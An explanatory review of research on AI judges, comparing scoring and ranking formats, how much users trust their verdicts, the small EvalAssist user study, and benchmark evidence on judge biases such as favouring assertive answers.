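# Trust in AI evaluators: do scoring, ranking and the type of task change how much users trust an AI's judgments?

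## What is an AI judge, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI judge, or AI evaluator, is a language model that assesses the quality of work by a person or another model. It receives the work, a written criterion such as "the summary is faithful to the article", and often background material such as a question or a source document. It returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasons. Whoever sets up the judge has to choose whether it scores each item or ranks several items against each other. Researchers have only begun to test whether that choice, or the type of work being judged, changes how much users trust the verdict.

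### Why models judge, and who reads the verdicts

Before language models could judge machine-written text, either people read it and graded it or a program compared it with a reference answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of both methods. Human grading is slow and costly, and graders disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, are cheap and repeatable, but they are designed for tasks with a fixed answer.

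A news story has no single correct headline. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) asked eight data scientists and engineers to set up an AI judge to find the best model for writing news headlines. One participant found it hard to word a criterion the model would understand, and sometimes just as hard to decide for themselves what makes a good title. A language model can apply a criterion written in ordinary words to thousands of such outputs. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, recommends model graders for open-ended answers and for facts embedded in a longer narrative.

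*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested five older OpenAI and Anthropic models on four sets of expert-graded work, including school essays and long biology answers. In several cases, an AI judge given the full rubric in a single prompt was as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Only three administrative assistants graded the 47 essays used in the human comparison, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers, so the savings in time and money are much better established than the equality in accuracy.

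Newer judges can do very well when a question has a right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with another model's answer and the verified solution, and asked whether the answer was correct. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. This figure probably overstates their ability a little, because they could see the solution and because the "true" label for 553 of the 600 items was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on.

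Open-ended tasks have no such anchor, and the usual evidence for AI judges there is that their verdicts correlate with human ones. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025) object that the human judgments may themselves be poor measurements. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5. Later studies that checked AI judges against those ratings had the judges score summaries one at a time or compare them in pairs, on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an AI judge explicitly checked it against human judgment. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026),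 most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections to it.

Developers use an AI judge's verdicts to choose between models or prompts, and they can look at hundreds at a time. Anthropic, the AI company, says the makers of the video editor Descript moved from manual grading to AI graders with criteria that the product team wrote, and that they still calibrate the graders periodically. A teacher who asks a model to mark an essay, however, has only one verdict about one pupil. A reviewer with a report on a manuscript and a recruiter with an applicant's score also have a single verdict, and none of the three is likely to have a test set to check the model against.

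Teachers also receive little guidance on using AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports a survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers from February and March 2026. Only 18% had received formal guidance on AI from their administrators, although earlier research had found that six in ten used AI for their work. Education Week (2026) reported from the same survey that 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. These figures show that teachers who let a model grade are mostly working out for themselves how far to trust it, but they do not show how many teachers do this.

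### Scoring and ranking the same four summaries

In scoring, the judge assesses each item alone against the criterion and returns a number or a label. Other names for this are direct assessment and pointwise judging. In ranking, the judge picks the better item in each pair, and a program orders the items by their wins. The literature mostly calls this pairwise comparison.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from IBM Research that offers both formats. Its screenshots show both applied to the same four summaries of a news article about the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*. The scoring judge could label a summary "Yes" for adequate or "No" for inadequate.

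| Summary | Score | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Auction house and dress, but no price | No | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| B. Price, auction house, place and film scenes | No | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| C. Garbled; "the wind" fetches $137,000 | No | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| D. Price and film scenes, but no auction house | No | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Scoring the four summaries took four separate assessments. Ranking them took six comparisons, because N items form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Each summary was compared once with each of the other three, and its win rate is its wins divided by N−1, here 3. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, so ten summaries need 45 comparisons and a hundred need 4,950, while scoring a hundred would take a hundred assessments. The number of comparisons doubles if the judge repeats each one in the opposite order to check for position bias, the tendency to favour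 an option because of where it appears in the prompt.

Summary B won every comparison but still got a "No" when scored. The reasons given for the score were that B merely copies the first two paragraphs of the article and leaves out crucial elements. The reasons given for the ranking were that B is more accurate and clearer than its rivals. These results are compatible, since a summary can have those flaws and still be better than the others. But a user who saw only the ranking would see a winner at 100% and could not tell that the same tool gave B a "No" when asked to score it.

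A win rate measures an item only relative to the others in the set, so it can change when the set does. If B is removed, D wins both of its remaining comparisons, and its win rate rises from 67% to 100% even though its text hasn't changed. The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed had seen a leaderboard of win rates, but they also wanted a breakdown of how each model did on each criterion.

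Scoring has the opposite problem, because it can fail to separate good answers from bad ones. If four answers get the same label, the labels give a developer no reason to pick B over C, even though C is barely English. A finer scale only partly helps. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes how GPT-4 scored answers out of ten in ELITR-Bench, a test of question answering over meeting transcripts. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A 7 and a 9 on that scale are therefore close to a tie.

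Ranking can also produce ties if the comparisons run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats D, D beats A, and all three beat C, then A, B and D each have a win rate of 67% and no summary wins. Users can at least see this tie, whereas they can't see from the scores alone that a gap between a 7 and a 9 is spurious.

Whether an AI judge should score or rank often depends on the situation. Dev and colleagues point out that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is no second response to compare, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that need an absolute judgment. A teacher with one essay, for example, has nothing to rank it against. A developer with four candidate prompts needs a ranking, then an absolute judgment of whether the best one is good enough to release.

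### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The vocabulary for describing how people treat such verdicts predates language models and comes largely from research on autopilots, ships and factories, which Lee and See (2004) drew together in *Trust in automation*. Their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which means trust that fits what the machine can do.

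They define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine, because other factors also affect it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A developer who has to sort 5,000 outputs by Friday may adopt the judge's verdicts despite having doubts about it.

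Stated trust in an AI judge is what users report, typically by rating their agreement with a sentence such as "I trusted the AI evaluator to judge the responses" on a five-point scale. Reliance is whether they adopt, change or reject its verdicts. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the judge is right and low where it is wrong, so measuring calibration requires knowing the judge's accuracy as well as what users report or do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

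For any single verdict there are four cases.

| | User accepts the verdict | User rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge is right** | (a) appropriate acceptance | (b) under-reliance |
| **Judge is wrong** | (c) over-reliance | (d) appropriate rejection |

Deciding whether an AI judge is right requires a standard from outside the judge. For a maths problem, that standard is the solution. For a summary, it is usually the opinion of several human readers, who will not all agree. If the criterion is purely a matter of preference, the table may not apply.

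Under-reliance on an AI judge can create extra work. In the study behind *Evalet* (2025), a tool for inspecting AI verdicts piece by piece, practitioners who failed to calibrate their trust often dismissed the judge altogether and went back to reading everything themselves.

Two rates follow from counting the cases:

- agreement with correct verdicts = a / (a + b)
- recovery from wrong verdicts = d / (c + d)

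The rate of over-reliance is one minus the second rate. Both rates are necessary, since a user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and a user who rejects everything does the reverse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise requires both for appropriate reliance, and notes that past research has often examined them separately.

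Counting how often people accept a judge's verdicts can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge gives 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, 80 of them right, and two users each accept 80. The first user accepts all the right verdicts and rejects all the wrong ones, so their rates of agreement with correct verdicts and recovery from wrong ones are both 100%. The second user accepts 80% of the verdicts at random, 64 right and 16 wrong, so their rates are 80% and 20%. The second user makes 68 correct decisions, twelve fewer than if they had accepted every verdict.

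*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that the rates also don't show whether a user who agrees with a correct verdict recognised that it was correct or already held the same opinion. The usual remedy is to ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. Researchers can then look only at cases where one of the two answers was correct and the other was wrong. Under definitions that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also adopts, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the user began wrong and the AI was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer, out of those where the user began right and the AI was wrong.

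### When two judges get the same rating

Suppose users give a scoring judge and a ranking judge the same average trust rating, 4 out of 5. If both judges are right 85% of the time, equal trust is appropriate. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, users have missed a 30-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and they are likely to over-rely on the weaker judge, under-rely on the stronger one, or both. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. In the EvalAssist experiment, 15 practitioners tried both formats and their stated trust did not differ. Whether equal trust was appropriate there depends on how often each judge was right.

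Equal trust in two equally accurate judges may also be misplaced. A trust rating of 4 out of 5 does not translate into an accuracy percentage, and users may trust two mediocre judges far too much. The judges may also make different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer, and found that switching the model could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. A lenient judge is worse for someone filtering bad examples out of training data, while a strict judge is worse for a pupil who may get no marks for a correct answer.

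## What happened when the same people used a scoring judge and a ranking judge?

One small experiment has had the same people use both formats. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 15 practitioners at IBM to evaluate three kinds of text with a scoring judge and a ranking judge, and to rate their trust after each task. The ratings did not differ significantly between the formats or between the kinds of text. In the 2025 version, published at the user-interface conference UIST, the researchers concluded that users perceive the two formats as "equally trustworthy". Fifteen people are too few to support that conclusion, and the procedure could have made the ratings more similar.

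### Six tasks, with judges that the participants set up

The researchers recruited colleagues who had already used EvalAssist and others who answered an announcement on the company's Slack channels. All had some experience of evaluating models, and their jobs ranged from research intern to distinguished engineer. After a practice task, each participant completed six tasks, doing each of three kinds once with scoring and once with ranking. In this within-subjects design, a person who trusts everything raises the ratings of both formats equally, so differences between people do not get mixed up with differences between formats. Participants did the tasks in different, randomly assigned orders so that practice or fatigue would not consistently favour one format.

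In the summarization task, participants judged summaries of a news article by "preference" and decided for themselves what made a summary preferable. In the email task, they judged how inclusive several invitations to an office Christmas party were. Four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5, had written the invitations. In the question-answering task, they judged how faithful a chatbot's answers were to a company policy document. One question was whether an employee can use a corporate credit card to upgrade to business class on a business trip. An answer counted as faithful if it contained only information from the document.

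The participants wrote the criteria themselves. A criterion for scoring was a question with a set of labels, such as "Yes" and "No" or "Excellent", "Good", "Average" and "Poor". A criterion for ranking was just a description of what to look for. Participants also chose the judge from four open models: Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), and Prometheus 8x7B, which its developers had trained specifically for judging. All four are much weaker than the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested in 2026.

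EvalAssist first prompted the model to assess the output against the criterion in writing. It then calculated how likely the model was to continue that assessment with each permitted answer, and took the most likely answer as the verdict. The permitted answers were the participant's own labels in scoring and the two outputs in ranking. It used a summary of the assessment as the explanation.

Users of EvalAssist can enter the result they expect for each output. In the published screenshot, which shows the summaries of the article about Vivien Leigh's dress, the user expected a "Yes" for summary B. The judge answered "No", so the tool marked a disagreement in that row and agreement in the other three. The user could then rewrite the criterion, change the labels, switch to another model, or decide that the judge was right and change the expected answer to "No". Participants in the experiment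 did all of these things. In their conference slides, Ashktorab and colleagues say participants refined the criteria until they felt satisfied. Participants filled in the survey only after that.

Two survey items measured trust:

- "I trusted the AI evaluator to judge the responses."
- "How confident were you in the model's judgements/evaluations?"

Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This scale suits the first item better than the second, which is a "how" question and can't be answered by agreeing or disagreeing. The items also measure slightly different things. A participant who has read four summaries and checked the judge's verdict on each can be very confident in those verdicts without trusting it to judge a fifth. The survey also asked whether the explanations and the position-bias indicator had helped, and how demanding the task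 had been.

### More runs and better-rated explanations with scoring

| Outcome | Scoring compared with ranking | Differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the judge | Not significant | Not significant |
| Runs of the judge per task | 0.72 more with scoring (p = 0.003) | None reported |
| Helpfulness of explanations | 0.73 points higher with scoring (p = 0.014) | Not significant (p = 0.92) |
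| Mental load | Not significant (p = 0.10) | Higher for summaries than for policy answers (p = 0.0008) |
| Agreement with the judge | None reported | Marginal (p = 0.08) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format, or the task, had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

The clearest effect of format was that participants ran the judge 0.72 more times per task with scoring than with ranking (F(1,14) = 12.64). Ashktorab and colleagues give the total number of runs as 131 in one place and 196 in another. Over 90 tasks (15 people with six each), the lower total works out to about 1.8 runs per task with scoring and 1.1 with ranking, and the higher total to about 2.5 and 1.8. Either way, participants rated their trust after very few runs, and if the lower total is right, most of them must have accepted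 the first ranking they got.

The researchers think that participants ran the scoring judge more often because they felt more engaged and more in control. Some participants' comments support this, but there are other explanations. A scoring criterion has more parts to adjust, since users can reword, add or remove labels as well as rewrite the question. Ranking may also have been slower because it needs extra comparisons. Participants could also have run the scoring judge more often because its judgments differed from theirs more often at first.

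Participants rated the explanations as more helpful with scoring than with ranking, by an average of 0.73 points out of five, and the gap did not vary significantly with the task. The researchers attribute it mostly to how the explanations were presented, rather than to scoring itself. In the scoring format, each explanation appeared next to its verdict. In the ranking format, each comparison had its own explanation, so participants had to click on a result to open a pop-up window and read several explanations to understand one rank. Participants did not notice many of these explanations. If the ranking judge had shown one short explanation beside each rank, its explanations might have been rated just as helpful.

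This result is also less certain than the one about the number of runs. The researchers tested the effect of format on at least six outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance. A simple correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The difference in runs easily meets that threshold, but the main test of the explanation ratings does not.

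Mental load differed by task, but not detectably by format. Participants rated the summaries 0.78 points more demanding than the policy answers. For the summaries, they had to decide for themselves what "good" meant, whereas the policy document determined much of what counted as a good answer in the question-answering task.

When the researchers asked at the end which format people preferred, seven chose scoring, four chose ranking, and four said it depended on the task or wanted to combine the two. This is weak evidence that people generally prefer scoring, because if 11 people chose by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time.

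One participant who preferred scoring pointed out that a ranking will order the outputs even if they are all bad, which makes the order irrelevant. Another noted that a ranking can sometimes be rearranged and still be correct. Those who preferred ranking liked not having to think up labels, especially for summaries, where one of them found "goodness" too abstract to divide into levels. A participant who chose neither would use scoring for classification or compliance, where every output matters, and ranking to find the single best output. These practitioners mostly chose a format based on what they needed to find out, and rarely mentioned whether they trusted it.

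### Trust, agreement and changed answers

The median trust rating was 4 out of 5. Participants who gave higher ratings mentioned good past experiences with a particular model, coherent explanations and, above all, verdicts that matched their own criteria. "Assessment aligned with my own," one of them wrote about the policy answers. Another had not fully trusted the judge at first, "but the explanations helped". Participants who gave lower ratings often felt that the model had imposed its own standards. One who used the ranking judge on the emails called it "opinionated" and said it "didn't enforce my criteria".

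The researchers quote three comments as reasons for trust, all from scoring tasks, and one as a reason for distrust, from a ranking task. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only four quotations and the researchers picked them as examples. But it is also compatible with a difference in trust that didn't show up in the ratings.

People may trust a judge more when it agrees with them, so a difference in agreement between scoring and ranking could affect trust. The reported results don't support the researchers' conclusion that people and the judge agreed more with scoring. The only effect on agreement they report is a marginal effect of the task (F(2,28) = 2.73, p = 0.08), with the largest gap between the policy answers and the emails.

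Counting agreements would be an awkward way to compare the formats, because a scoring judge is more likely than a ranking judge to agree with the user by chance. A judge that picks "Yes" or "No" at random will match the user's expected label half the time. If a judge ranks four outputs at random, each has a one-in-four chance of landing where the user expected. Participants could also make agreement more likely by simplifying their labels. One replaced "Absolutely", "Somewhat" and "No" with "Yes" and "No", which raises the chance of a random match from a third to a half without making the judge any better.

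Agreement could also rise because some participants changed their expected answers partway through a task to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanations. The researchers say these explanations often convinced participants. One participant wrote that, on the policy task, the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and helped identify gaps in a quick assessment.

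A participant who overlooked a sentence in the policy document is right to change their answer when the judge points it out, but someone can also abandon a correct answer after reading a fluent explanation. The experiment cannot separate appropriate acceptance from over-reliance because nobody established the correct answers in advance. Doing so was probably impossible for the summaries and emails, since each participant applied a personal criterion. High agreement at the end of a task is also poor evidence that the judge was accurate, because either the participant's or the judge's answers could have changed to produce it.

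### How large a difference could 15 people miss?

The experiment may have found no significant difference in trust because people trust the two formats equally, or because it was too small to detect a difference. Knowing the smallest difference it could detect would help distinguish these explanations.

Take each participant's average trust in the scoring judge and subtract their average trust in the ranking judge. The mean of those 15 differences, divided by their standard deviation, is the standardised difference, d. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

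d = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n

where n is the number of participants, 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For 15 participants the formula gives 0.72, and a correction for the small sample raises that to about 0.78. By the conventions of psychology, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference.

Converting this into points on the trust scale requires the spread of the trust ratings, but Ashktorab and colleagues report no means, F value or confidence interval for trust. The spread of the explanation ratings can be used instead, because participants gave both ratings in the same survey and on the same five-point scale. With only two formats, F is the square of t, so the F of 7.79 for explanations gives a t of 2.79. The standard deviation of participants' differences between the two formats is then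 0.73 × √15 / 2.79, or about 1.0 point.

If the trust ratings varied as much as the explanation ratings, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 0.8 points, such as averages of 4.2 and 3.4. It would have had only about a 44% chance of detecting a true gap of half a point. If the two averages had been equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −0.56 to +0.56 points. If scoring had come out half a point ahead, the difference would not have been significant, and the interval would have extended past a full point in favour of scoring.

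This experiment could easily miss a sizeable difference, as its result for mental load shows. The effect of format on load was not significant (F = 3.02), even though it corresponds to a standardised difference of 0.45 among these participants. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest difference worth studying in psychology, and calculates that detecting it with 80% power takes 52 people who each try both conditions. With 15 people, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 is about 30%. Trust could have differed between formats as much as load did, but readers cannot tell without the F value for trust.

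Showing that two formats inspire equal trust requires a different test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result only means that the data would be unsurprising if the true difference were zero. They might be just as unsurprising if it were not. Researchers can never prove that a difference is exactly zero, but they can rule out differences large enough to matter. They decide beforehand on the smallest difference they would care about, say 0.2 in either direction, then run two one-sided tests to show that the true difference is greater than −0.2 and less than +0.2. If both tests are significant, they can treat the formats as equivalent for practical purposes.

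If the true difference is zero, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of success is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest difference that matters. For a Δ of 0.2, that comes to 215 people. The table compares the number of participants needed to detect a difference with the number needed to rule it out.

| Standardised difference | People needed to detect it | People needed to rule it out |
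|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 15 | about 15 |

Which row applies depends on how large a difference in trust has to be to matter. A company choosing a default format for its tool might reasonably ignore a difference of a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Ruling out a difference of half a point, a more lenient standard, would take 35 participants, and the experiment had less than half that many.

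The result still makes a very large difference in trust unlikely, since the experiment had a good chance of finding one and did find large effects on the number of runs and the explanation ratings. Any difference in trust among these 15 people must also have been smaller than about 0.55 standard deviations, or it would have been significant. "Equally trustworthy" is a much stronger claim than these results support, and so is Ashktorab and colleagues' statement in a later summary that "trust levels remained consistent" between the formats.

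Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, as Brysbaert explains, because only large observed differences reach significance. In this experiment, a format effect had to be at least 0.55 to be significant, so the true advantage of scoring in the explanation ratings may well be less than the observed 0.73 points.

Small samples are common in this field. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) looked at every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that the most common sample size was 12. Fifteen people are enough to discover that a user might add a budget limit to an "inclusivity" criterion, or that users often miss explanations behind a pop-up. Researchers also commonly read a non-significant result as "no difference". Lakens searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect", found them in 108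 articles, and concluded that almost all of those articles had relied on non-significance alone.

### How the procedure could have evened out the ratings

A larger experiment with the same procedure might still have found equal trust, because participants rated each judge only after working with it until they were satisfied. Suppose someone would give the scoring judge a 3 after its first run and the ranking judge a 4. They rewrite the scoring criterion twice, the verdicts improve, and they end up giving both judges a 4. The survey results would then show no difference, even though the scoring judge took two more rounds of work. Participants did more runs with scoring, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Asking for a rating after the first run as well as the last would have shown whether participants trusted the two formats equally at the start.

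Being able to switch models had a similar effect, because participants who distrusted one judge could try another, and their final rating applied to the one they ended up with. In the policy task, one participant kept the same criterion but changed both the model and the number of labels. The trust ratings therefore compare the two formats as each participant finally configured them, with up to four different models used in each format.

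The criteria varied even more than the models. Some participants required an inclusive email to mention every major holiday. Others wanted it to mention no culture at all, and one took inclusivity to be about money and checked whether the gift exchange stayed within $40. In the summarization task, one participant wanted a summary about a fifth as long as the article, while others asked the judge for the "best" summary without defining it. Two people who gave a judge a 4 could have been rating judges that applied opposite standards. This variation is realistic because practitioners do write their own criteria, but it adds noise to the ratings and makes a difference between formats harder to detect.

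Some participants also gave the ranking judge instructions suited to a scoring judge. Some told it to review each summary independently, although the tool still had it choose between two. Others wrote rules for when an output was "good" or "bad" instead of rules for comparing outputs. The researchers attribute this partly to the tool, which did not show users how it would turn their words into a prompt, and they recommend making the prompts visible.

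Putting the ranking judge's explanations in pop-up windows could have raised or lowered trust in it. Visible explanations increased trust for at least one participant, so the ranking judge might have earned higher ratings if its explanations had been in plain view. But explanations can also expose a judge's mistakes. One participant who ranked emails wrote that the explanations had revealed the AI's shortcomings, and that several rounds of refining the criteria had failed to fix them. Hiding the explanations may have kept participants from noticing such problems. Because the experiment compared scoring with visible explanations to ranking with mostly hidden ones, it cannot isolate the effect of the format.

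The choice of participants may also have affected the ratings. Some had used EvalAssist before and may have already had a settled opinion of it, which a handful of short tasks would be unlikely to change. People who keep using a tool also tend to be those who trust it enough to continue. All of the participants worked for the company that built the tool, so they may have rated it more generously than outsiders would. None of this obviously favours one format, but it could have pushed the ratings for both towards the top of the scale. The median was 4 out of a maximum of 5, which left little room for users to rate one judge higher than the other.

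The researchers acknowledge several of these problems. They call the pop-ups a weakness of the ranking format that needs a redesign, and they suggest that future studies investigate how different types of explanation affect trust. They also warn that participants tended to tailor their criteria too closely to the example in front of them. According to the slides, 37% of the changes to the criteria made them more specific, and a criterion that worked for summaries of one article often did not work for summaries of others. The team has also updated EvalAssist since the experiment, according to the slides, so the results may not apply to the current interface.

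The warning about narrow criteria matters for trust because practitioners are supposed to test a criterion on a few outputs in EvalAssist and then export it to judge a large dataset. Participants rated their trust at the testing stage, when they could read every output and compare each verdict with their own opinion. They faced little uncertainty and had nothing obvious at stake, though trust in Lee and See's sense involves both uncertainty and stakes. A participant might give both judges a 4 on four familiar summaries but still trust one much more than the other to judge 5,000 new ones.

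The experiment did not include that second stage, so it does not show how either judge would have performed there. In separate benchmark tests, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) found that their judges were generally better at ranking than at scoring (*EvalAssist: LLM-as-a-Judge Simplified*). If that was also true of the judges in the experiment, users' equal trust in the two formats did not match how well the judges performed.

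## Does a scoring judge or a ranking judge deserve more trust?

Ranking did better in the benchmark tests by Desmond and colleagues, but scoring did better in other tests. Ranking is better at telling apart answers of similar quality, while scoring is less affected by features irrelevant to the criterion, such as a confident tone. Both advantages arise largely because comparisons respond to small differences between answers that often don't affect scores.

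### Telling similar answers apart

Comparing two essays is easier than scoring one because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently. People tend to find it easier too. *Comparative Judgement*, an explainer from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which a measure of agreement between people comparing students' work ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is total agreement.

Models' scores are often too coarse to separate good answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different numbers and gave both answers in a pair the same score two-thirds of the time.

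Landesberg measured "recovery", the improvement of a judge's choices over random ones as a share of the improvement from perfect choices. If the best answer is worth 0.90 and a random one 0.74, a judge whose picks average 0.78 has a recovery of 25%. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores gave a recovery of 21%. Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats.

| | Scoring | Ranking |
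|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score, although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could tell apart answers that it scored equally.

Ranking did not always do better. In a stricter test that used all six comparisons among four answers and accounted for cost, it did worse than scoring for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small pilot, for GPT-5. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set, which made the answers differ more, raised scoring's recovery from 21% to 67%. A better judge also helped, with GPT-5.2 reaching 69% recovery from scores alone on a sample of 500 prompts.

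Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they usually produce a winner even when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times by scoring and 50 times by comparison. The average scores of the two answers typically differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten, yet the judges still picked winners when comparing them. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the most common verdict for that pair, partly because the order of the answers varied. For about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did. Yagubyan chose close pairs on purpose, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But a user who sees a single verdict can't tell whether the judge consistently prefers that answer or picked it almost at random.

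### Getting the order right but the marks wrong

The main reason to use scoring is that it judges work against an absolute standard, but this only helps if the judge applies the standard correctly. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, which summarises a University of Cambridge project, reports that AI marks put essays in the right degree band only 35–63% of the time, depending on the university. The marks bunched towards the middle and were least accurate at grade boundaries and for the best and worst work.

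A judge like this can still be good at ordering essays. If it marks every essay ten points too low, the order is perfect, but some students who should have passed fail. It is therefore useful to measure scoring and ranking separately, as Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) do in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. A teacher could reasonably trust such a judge to find the five weakest essays in a class but not to decide who passes.

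### What happens when the worse answer sounds more confident

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a change of style could reverse a judge's verdict. Four open models judged pairs of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing and maths. After each verdict, the researchers told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a different style but keep the facts the same, including any mistakes. The judges then assessed the pair again, and the researchers counted how often the verdict flipped.

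| Change to the losing answer | Flips with scoring | Flips with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More polite and agreeable | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges were not clearly better. With ranking, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped slightly more often than the 3-billion one.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because MT-Bench has no official right answers and some readers may reasonably prefer a more confident answer. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 400 prompts whose formatting instructions a program could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". They told the judges to assess only whether the answers followed these instructions, which made tone irrelevant. When both answers followed all the instructions, judges that scored the answers gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases, but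 judges that ranked them declared a tie in only 2–7%.

The researchers also paired answers that followed all three instructions with answers that broke one or more. Scoring and ranking could both identify the better answer. But when the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, ranking became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Scoring accuracy hardly changed.

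This weakness could affect leaderboards. When the researchers made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, those models rose considerably on a leaderboard based on comparisons, while the changes were smaller on one based on scores.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, likewise found that comparing answers strengthened judges' bias towards long answers and an authoritative tone. They suggest having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them.

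Scoring can be swayed too, since about 9% of its verdicts flipped. In the University of Cambridge project, AI systems gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### How a small bias decides a close comparison

An example shows how the same bias can affect scoring and ranking so differently. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its true quality, on a scale from 1 to 7, plus 0.3 points if the answer sounds assertive. Answer A has a true quality of 6.1 and answer B has a true quality of 6.0.

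1. At first, neither answer is assertive. Scoring rounds both to 6, and A wins the comparison by 0.1.
2. Someone rewrites B to sound assertive, which raises the judge's impression of it to 6.3.
3. Scoring still rounds both answers to 6, but B now wins the comparison by 0.2.

Any bias above 0.1 reverses this comparison, but B's score doesn't change until the judge's impression of B reaches 6.5. A scoring judge would score B higher only if a rounding boundary fell between the two impressions, as with 6.4 and 6.6. Because the impressions are 0.2 apart and the boundaries are a full point apart, this would happen for about one in five such pairs, while a ranking judge would rank B first every time. If A were two points better than B, the bias would not reverse the order in either format.

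In this example, the bias affects scoring less because the scores are coarse, which is also why GPT-5's scores failed to separate good answers in Landesberg's test. A judge that reported 6.1 and 6.3 instead of rounding would put B first in both formats. Finer scores could therefore separate answers better but also be more affected by bias.

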